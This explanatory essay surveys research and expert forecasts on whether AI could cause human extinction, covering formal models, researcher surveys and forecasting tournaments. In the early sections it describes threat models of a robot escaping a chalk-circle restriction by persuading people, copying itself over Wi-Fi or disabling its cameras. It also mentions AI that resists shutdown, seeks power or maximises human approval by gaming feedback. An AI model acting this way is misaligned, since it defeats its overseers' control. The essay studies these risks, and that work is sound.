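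2. An AI with the wrong goal will have reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions will not stop a sufficiently powerful AI, because the world offers many ways round them.

They illustrate the last step with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to act for it, upload a copy of itself over the Wi-Fi, or damage its cameras so that it no longer sees the circle. It could also find a way to manipulate people that its makers never imagined.

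A direct test could kill everyone, and less direct experiments often require more powerful AI, so Kovarik and colleagues ask what theory can do.

### How an inaccurate model can test an argument

Suppose Alice has built a rocket to land on the Moon, and Bob thinks it will miss. He argues that the rocket is pointing at where the Moon is now, and that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model that tests his argument must include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's movement and the rocket's travel time. It can be inaccurate in other ways, and Alice and Bob don't need to know enough physics to predict the whole flight.

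A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this purpose. But a model can include everything on the list and still mislead if it treats the Moon as a point. The real Moon moves about 1 km a second and has a radius of about 1,740 km, so a rocket aimed at where its centre was at launch would still hit if it arrived within about half an hour. In the model with a point-sized Moon, the rocket would miss however fast it flew. Kovarik and colleagues therefore offer their conditions as a way to rule models out, and don't claim that a model that meets them is good enough.

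Refuting Bob's argument also wouldn't prove that the rocket will land, since it could miss for some other reason. Similarly, a model that refuted the four-step argument would be no evidence about the risk from people who use AI to kill on purpose.

### The conditions

Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition from each step of the argument and add one that applies to any argument.

| What the model must have | Why | An example that fails |
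|---|---|---|
| Human concepts are not basic parts of it | Otherwise specifying a goal is easy | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Otherwise disruption brings it little | Gather Town, a site for virtual conferences whose many parts are inert |
| Human extinction is a possible outcome | The argument is about extinction | Coast Runners, where the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
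| The agent has some way round restrictions | Otherwise restrictions always work | A model of the Earth built in the computer game Minecraft |
| Its designers tried to make it resemble what they are studying | Otherwise its results may have nothing to do with the world | Chess, used as a model of a medieval war |

Any one of the robot's methods is enough to meet the fourth condition: the agent can act through others, copy itself, interfere with whatever enforces the restrictions, or exploit something its designers didn't know about.

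The last condition requires only that whoever chose the model honestly tried to pick one that resembles the real world. Choosing a world exactly like ours except that advanced AI is impossible would break this condition, even if advanced AI did turn out to be impossible, because nobody knows that now.

Kovarik and colleagues also require that, for each goal of interest, a team of outstanding experts be able to find a near-optimal strategy and prove that it is near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this requirement, but the real world doesn't. A model that fails only this requirement could still be useful for experiments, though not for rigorous proofs.

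### Three solvable models

Kovarik and colleagues did not assess the shutdown example, the 2013 race game or Jones's growth model, so the verdicts in this table are not theirs.

| Condition | Shutdown example | Race game | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concepts are not basic parts | No: shutdown is a single state | No: safety is a single number | No: being alive has a set value |
| Almost anything can be dismantled | No | No | No |
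| Extinction is possible | No | Only if "disaster" means extinction | Yes |
| The AI can get round restrictions | No: it has a fixed list of moves | No: the AI makes no choices | No: the AI makes no choices |
| Designed to resemble an AI pursuing a goal | Partly | No: it resembles rival developers | No: it resembles a society weighing a risk |
| Experts can solve it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three models are easy to solve, largely because they leave out most of what the four-step argument depends on. They therefore can't test that argument, but we can still use them to study the questions they were built for. A model of whether hostility makes developers less careful doesn't need an AI that can dismantle the Earth, and the shutdown example needs only a few states to show why an agent might keep running.

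People can conclude too much or too little from such models. A high risk in the race game isn't evidence that AI would kill everyone, because the danger of careless development is an input. The game also doesn't include a realistic AI, but that is no reason to reject what it implies about competition.

### Whether the argument is beyond science

Each condition seems to make a model harder to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues infer that any model meeting all of them may be too complex to solve. If experiments also require dangerous AI, current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk is real.

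They present this as a conjecture. They describe many environments that meet some of the conditions and report that none is solvable. But they chose these examples to show that the conditions differ from one another, and many of the examples are deliberately contrived. Nor can a list of unsolvable examples show that no solvable environment exists.

Their demand for solvability also seems stronger than a test of the argument requires. Mathematicians can prove that the first player in the board game Hex can force a win, although nobody has found a winning strategy for large boards. Someone might similarly prove that every near-optimal strategy for a goal uses up what people need to live, without finding any of those strategies. Turner and colleagues' theorems already work somewhat like this, since they show what is optimal for most reward functions without solving for each one.

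If the conjecture is right, nobody could rigorously demonstrate the danger even if it were real. The lack of a demonstration, which sceptics sometimes cite as evidence of safety, would then be evidence of neither safety nor danger. Kovarik and colleagues' neutrality reflects this.

Readers of the online announcement, also titled *Extinction Risks from AI*, mostly questioned the choice of outcome. One objected that literal extinction depends on matters that are very hard to reason about, such as whether aliens would trade resources for human minds. Kovarik replied that the method doesn't depend on the exact outcome, because its purpose is to find out what a model must contain. Another reader thought that a model of literal extinction must also include incentives for an AI to keep people alive. An AI that cared nothing for people might still do so if another AI would pay it to, so a model without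 such incentives would resemble a model with a stationary Moon. The reader suggested redefining "extinction" as an outcome in which people are powerless and their fate depends entirely on an AI that doesn't care about them. That would avoid the extra condition, but the model would then test a different claim.

### Attempts to build a model

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes close to proving a version of the hypothesis. It studies objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. Under its assumptions, almost any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the objective contains a huge amount of information about what its designers want.

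Let *v* be the lowest value that counts as safe. Let *u* be roughly the value that results when a capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. (More exactly, *u* is the average value for the best such goal plus half the standard deviation.) Let *p* be the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it chose. A safe objective then needs at least

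(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))]

bits of information about the designers' preferences. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* is there because a safe outcome may be unattainable, so the objective also has to rank many alternatives correctly.

If *v* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. With *p* at one in ten, the minimum is 40 bits; at one in a billion, it is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which isn't obviously infeasible. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be far larger, since describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured the inputs to the theorem's formula.

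In this model, an incompetent agent is safe. A robot running on an untrained neural network will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can make even a poor objective useful. This is compatible with Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which applies only to goals pursued to the extreme.

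The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns people hate one blackout learns nothing about how they value a slightly different one. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues hope that designers could do better by correcting the objective as the agent works. Kovarik and colleagues had already warned that an AI could treat continual human feedback as another target and maximise people's approval over the long term.

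Judged by the conditions, the model still leaves out much of the four-step argument. Its outcomes are abstract items with assigned values, and it contains no bodies, resources or restrictions. The second and third steps are meant to establish that an arbitrary goal leads to a nearly worthless world, but the model assumes this by taking *u* to be close to zero.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, ran into the trade-off between realism and solvability directly. They compare an agent's performance with two reference values: B, the value if nobody deploys the agent, and U, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if it is no higher than

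(1 − η)B + ηU.

They calculated B and U for a grid of 48 by 48 squares on which people have been moving towards a square they like. B is about 7.8 and U is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. But they concede that a person might not recognise any path through the grid as a catastrophe.

Their other example is a Minecraft world in which a player has spent a long time building a city. Losing the city would be a recognisable disaster, and a random arrangement of a billion blocks would almost certainly contain no city. But the argument also requires every equally simple way of generating worlds to be just as bad. They think this very likely, because a 12-character computer program is too short to describe a park or a fine building. They don't prove it, so their argument about the city remains informal, whereas they could solve the grid exactly.

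### Testing the parts separately

Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the problem into independent parts, each simple enough to study in its own model. The step about imperfect goals has received the most attention. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimising a measure too hard depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Depending on how those large errors are distributed, too much optimisation may be useless for the true goal or harm it.

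In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent whose values almost match ours could still be disastrous. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which makes four possible arrangements. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it will cause the crash if it is powerful enough. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 arrangements. An agent could then disagree with people about fewer than one in a million of them and still choose the worst.

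In another of their models, the agent values everything people value but gives those things different weights. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. This model answers Sven Neth's objection that an earlier one considered only agents that ignored some human value altogether.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such agents can exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Suppose, for example, that training makes the agent misjudge one of the million arrangements, chosen at random, and assign it a random value between 0 and 1. If the best arrangement is worth 0.9 and only one causes a crash, the chance that the agent aims for a crash is about one in ten million. If nearly all the arrangements cause crashes, the chance is almost 10%. To choose between these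 figures, we would need to know how training makes mistakes and what share of possible futures is disastrous.

Researchers can also study the step from disruption to extinction separately. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that killing everyone "wouldn't be that easy". This is a reason to doubt that an AI with limited power would succeed, but it doesn't refute a hypothesis about an AI with unlimited power.

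Experiments can test how well particular restrictions hold, but it is much less clear what tests on today's systems imply about far more capable ones. Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* imagines aliens who expect a human spaceship to arrive in ten years and, to learn whether the humans will conquer them, experiment on mice. The essay is significantly more hopeful about experiments on small AI models, but says that most machine-learning researchers don't take the comparison seriously enough.

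Even if researchers established every part of the argument, they might not be able to combine the results, because two results support a single argument for extinction only if their assumptions can both be true of the same AI in the same world. Cross and colleagues' agent shares human values about almost every state of the world, while Turner and colleagues treat every rearrangement of an agent's rewards as equally relevant. An agent with nearly human values is a very unusual member of that set, so we can't infer from a theorem about most of its members whether this agent would resist shutdown.

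## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Kovarik and colleagues suspect that no solvable model can test whether AI would cause extinction, but we can still ask the people who might know best how likely extinction is. AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and in a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters debated the question for four months. The groups' median answers range from 0.38% to 10%, partly because the questions differed.

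### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2022 round received 738 replies from people who had published at two leading conferences. In 2023, AI Impacts added four more venues and received 2,778 replies.

In the 2023 round, nearly all participants estimated the long-run effect on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

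| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |

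People asked about losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about disasters from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one such disaster and can't be more probable than all of them together. Chance alone would produce a four-point gap between the groups about one time in ten, so the wording of the question may have had no effect. If it did, a likely reason is that a disaster is easier to imagine when the question names its cause.

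Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap. The form of the question also mattered. People asked for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach a given level put the 50% date 17 years away, while people asked for the chance by a given year put it 34 years away.

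Despite the median of 5%, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The survey also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power, which is central to Carlsmith's argument, was the only trait with a median answer below 50%.

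AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed 1,580 replies. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

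The median on that question doubled from 5% a year earlier. A small shift in answers can cause this because hardly anyone gives a number between 5% and 10%. In 2023, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less and 47% gave 10% or more, which leaves at most 3% in between. Across all three extinction questions, the share who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%.

The mean and the median can also move differently. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. A journalist could accurately have reported either that researchers' worry had dropped by a third or that it had not changed. In the 2024 answers, a minority of respondents with very high estimates pulled the mean well above the median.

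### Who replies, and to what

The response rate was 10%, and about half of the respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. Among everyone AI Impacts invited, the share who would have done so could be anywhere from about 5%, if no nonrespondents would have, to about 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates. That reduces the concern about differences they could observe, but worried researchers could still have been more willing to reply than unworried ones with the same job and background.

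AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey method argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is, and attributes these partly to AI Impacts' own terse description of the 2022 round. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws names from.

Critics have also objected to framing a survey around extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that this inflates the danger and distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The criticism fits the results of another study, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. But the two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can give extinction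 a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which they expect to see this year.

Repeating the question doesn't necessarily add evidence either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' general question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts have never agreed so closely, but the models probably learned from published polls of those experts, so their agreement mostly reflects those polls.

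The 2024 answers may already be out of date. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster than the speed at the time, 29% the same speed and 34% slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The year's incidents may have changed people's minds, but the two surveys also asked different questions.

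### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to get more careful answers than a survey can. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

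Grace and colleagues list the medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risk | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The intervals estimate how much each median might change with a different set of similar people, not how uncertain anyone is about AI. The AI experts' interval is so wide that it overlaps the superforecasters', although the experts' median is eight times as high.

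The contrast is clearer between the superforecasters and the experts on nuclear and biological risk, whose intervals don't overlap. These experts had no special knowledge of AI, so knowing more about AI can't fully explain the gap. People who choose to study catastrophes may be more inclined to expect them. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where the best guess is often that little will change, and they may have wrongly applied that assumption here. The medians alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

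All these figures are below the 5% to 10% from AI Impacts' surveys, but the questions differed. The tournament's question covered only extinction by a set date. AI Impacts' questions also covered permanent disempowerment, and only one had a time limit. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to take power and leave people alive than to kill everyone could consistently answer 1% in the tournament and 20% in the survey.

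### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included many questions with earlier deadlines. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. These 38 cover subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and progress in AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

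Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three standard tests of language models, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The two groups were similarly accurate overall, so the superforecasters presumably did better than the experts on other subjects.

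These errors are a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. Based on the Olympiad result alone, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally should now give about 79% of the weight to the experts and 21% to the superforecasters. The other three tests add less evidence than they seem to, because all four results stem from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

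It's much less clear what the errors imply about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster expected dangerously powerful AI in 2060 and gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over those 40 years. If the AI arrives in 2030 instead, the danger lasts 70 years and, at the same yearly risk, the estimate rises to about 0.67%. To reach the AI experts' 3%, the superforecaster would also have to judge each year about four and a half times as dangerous. That might be reasonable, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but tests of AI's mathematical ability can't establish that it is.

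The same applies to the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions in 2023. They already gave his possibility premise 80%, so raising it to 100% would multiply their overall probability of catastrophe by only 1.25. That probability was low because of their answers on the later premises, which the resolved questions barely cover.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel several times a year. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the institute sought computer scientists, economists, people in industry and AI researchers whom policymakers would likely consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

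Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which a panel estimated when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Many superforecasters have therefore corrected for whatever made them underestimate AI in 2022.

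They may not have corrected enough. The survey opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest tasks AI could do with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours. All three groups expected that figure to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already came close to that level.

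In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gives 70%. People who give very different chances of extinction can therefore agree that serious accidents or attacks are likely, but they would still have to disagree about how far such an event could spread.

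The threshold for harm matters a great deal in these reports. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an assessment from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm", meaning over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years unless developers add safeguards. The same article quotes Hinton's 10% estimate for the death of everyone. A reader who remembers only "10%" will confuse the two outcomes, although the second involves thousands of times more deaths than the one-million threshold.

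Many of the panel's questions will have answers within a few years, so it can build the track record on AI that the 2022 participants lacked. It would be especially useful to know whether people who forecast AI accidents well give systematically higher or lower chances of extinction. Even a strong pattern might not show whose extinction forecasts are more accurate, though, because skill at predicting survivable accidents may not extend to predicting extinction.

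### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

A probability estimate doesn't show why someone holds it, so Field surveyed 111 AI specialists about the beliefs behind such estimates. He wrote to 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements based on objections that researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

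The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Many people held a mix of these views. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

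Field also measured how well people knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term well, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

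The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Or the correlation could come largely from the safety researchers, who were about 9% of the sample and mostly came from a single fellowship programme. They scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else, on a five-point scale, on whether the risks are overstated. If they also rated their familiarity two points higher, and the typical spread across the whole sample was 1.3 points, their presence alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2. This would be true even if knowing the concept made no difference to anyone else.

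Field ran one small experiment that bears on cause and effect. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, part of an essay by Aschenbrenner and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading a few paragraphs is also very different from studying the subject for years.

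A sceptic could also reverse Field's explanation and claim that alarm comes from ignorance of how these systems work, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Both explanations treat a difference in reading as an error on one side. If safety researchers read mainly arguments for danger and engineers read mainly about systems that follow instructions, each group could know its own literature well without having seen a balanced sample of the reasons for and against concern.

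### Where podcast guests part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of disagreement in long interviews rather than questionnaires, using transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared their work and made the final choice.

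The models sorted premises into five types: forecasts, values, definitions, causal claims, and claims about present or past facts. They could also fill in premises that a speaker had left unstated. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They searched each contradictory pair for its "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled the others.

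| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The speakers mostly agreed about the facts. Two thirds of the roots of their disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what. Arguments about AI companions on the same podcast depended more on values and definitions, such as whether a friendship with a machine is a real friendship.

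LeCun and Yampolskiy were guests. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulation by other systems, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence permanently to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement between the two to whether progress will be slow enough for safety work to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second try. The same dispute about recovery arose with the formula for accumulating errors.

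The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that nobody has a credible near-term route to superintelligence, or that a designed system would lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. This split resembles Field's division between agents and tools, though Koçak and colleagues used a different method and studied mostly different people.

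Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found no invented content and had no reservations about 196. But this check covered only the extraction, and language models also identified which premises conflicted and which conflicts were fundamental. Forecasts and causal claims can also be hard to separate, as in "AI will escape control because it can copy itself", which is both. The sample is also narrow, because one host chose the guests and the thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions.

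Values may account for a small share partly because the 209 conclusions in this part of the study are about existential risk, and almost everyone treats extinction as bad. Ruth and Tom agreed on a 2% chance of extinction but still disagreed about whether to build AI, because they valued extra consumption differently. A study of disagreements over what governments should do about the risk might therefore find more conflicts over values.

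### Whether the numbers deserve any weight

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster could justify a probability with a reference class (a set of similar past cases), a well-tested theory or a good record on similar questions. Human extinction from AI has no close precedents, no accepted theory predicts it, and nobody has a record of forecasting events like it.

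Superforecasters do have a track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it hardly tests their skill with very small probabilities. A common scoring rule penalises forecasters by the square of their error. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01 to the average penalty. Saying 3% when the true chance is 0.38%, which is the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters, adds only about 0.0007, a fifteenth as much. A forecaster could regularly make the second mistake and still rank near the top.

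Waiting for forecasters to build a track record would take too long. Even if 87 independent dangers like this one passed without disaster, the evidence would favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by only about ten to one.

The tournament's organisers accept that both groups might be wrong, but reply that people need a common set of figures before they can say how much more or less worried they are than others, and why. Grace and colleagues treat researchers' predictions as one piece of evidence, not as a reliable guide to the truth. This is a good defence of collecting the estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, but it doesn't justify putting 0.38% or 10% into a calculation like Jones's and acting on the answer.

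But governments still have to judge the risk, even if they refuse to use a number. A government that lets development continue because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the danger were low enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments can choose policies that help whether the risk is high or low, such as better defences against cyberattacks. That works for measures with small downsides, but not for a long pause, which would do great harm if the danger were negligible and might be essential if it were not.

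Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on the figures either, and read their spread as a sign of an immature field. If engineers' estimates of the chance that a new bridge would collapse ran from under 1% to near certainty, people wouldn't average the estimates and drive across. They would conclude that the engineers didn't yet understand bridges. Such disagreement is a strong reason to doubt any developer who claims to have shown that superintelligence would be safe, but it isn't evidence that the true risk is near the top of the range. LeCun could agree that the field is immature and add that this is why nobody is about to build superintelligence.

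Both pairs of writers thus start from the same ignorance but disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop AI development until the builders can show it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs better grounds than contested personal probabilities before it restricts what people may do.

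## Eight weeks of structured debate between sceptics and the concerned

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts argued for four months and still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. Some critics said that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for concern, and others that the tournament lacked experts who could make those arguments well. To test these complaints, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the method adversarial collaboration. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both look for evidence that would change their minds.

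### The two groups and what they did

In the earlier tournament, the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the participants as generalist forecasters and domain experts. Those categories do not match the two groups exactly, since two of the sceptics were domain experts and several concerned participants had good forecasting records.

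Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended the first candidates for the concerned group before the organisers searched more widely. The organisers also chose the two groups because their views differed. We therefore can't infer from the groups' median estimates what superforecasters or AI researchers in general believe, but the study can still show why these particular people disagree.

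The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

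The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's. If AI systems took permanent control but left billions of people alive, his disempowerment premise would be true, but the answer to this question would normally be "no".

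### How far the estimates moved

| Estimate of the risk by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change that would have happened without the debate. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive.

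Small changes are not unusual for this method. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the forecasters had only each other's arguments, most of which were not new.

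Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have understood each other, they might expect different events by 2030, they might expect different events later, or they might disagree about matters more general than AI.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end of the project, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' summary of the case for worry closely matched the concerned group's own: progress is fast, nobody knows how to solve alignment, instrumental convergence is likely, and companies have incentives to be careless. The concerned group summarised the sceptics' case equally well, saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for worry are mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before.

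In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against a failure of understanding, but in their conclusion they call it strong evidence. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because a person can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The sceptics also had extra reading and question sessions, so the study is a better test of whether they had heard the case for worry than of whether the concerned group had absorbed the case against it.

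The result counts against Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. These sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. But they had kept their estimates low through the earlier tournament, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

### How to value a crux

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For every question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

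Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives some question a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the present estimate:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

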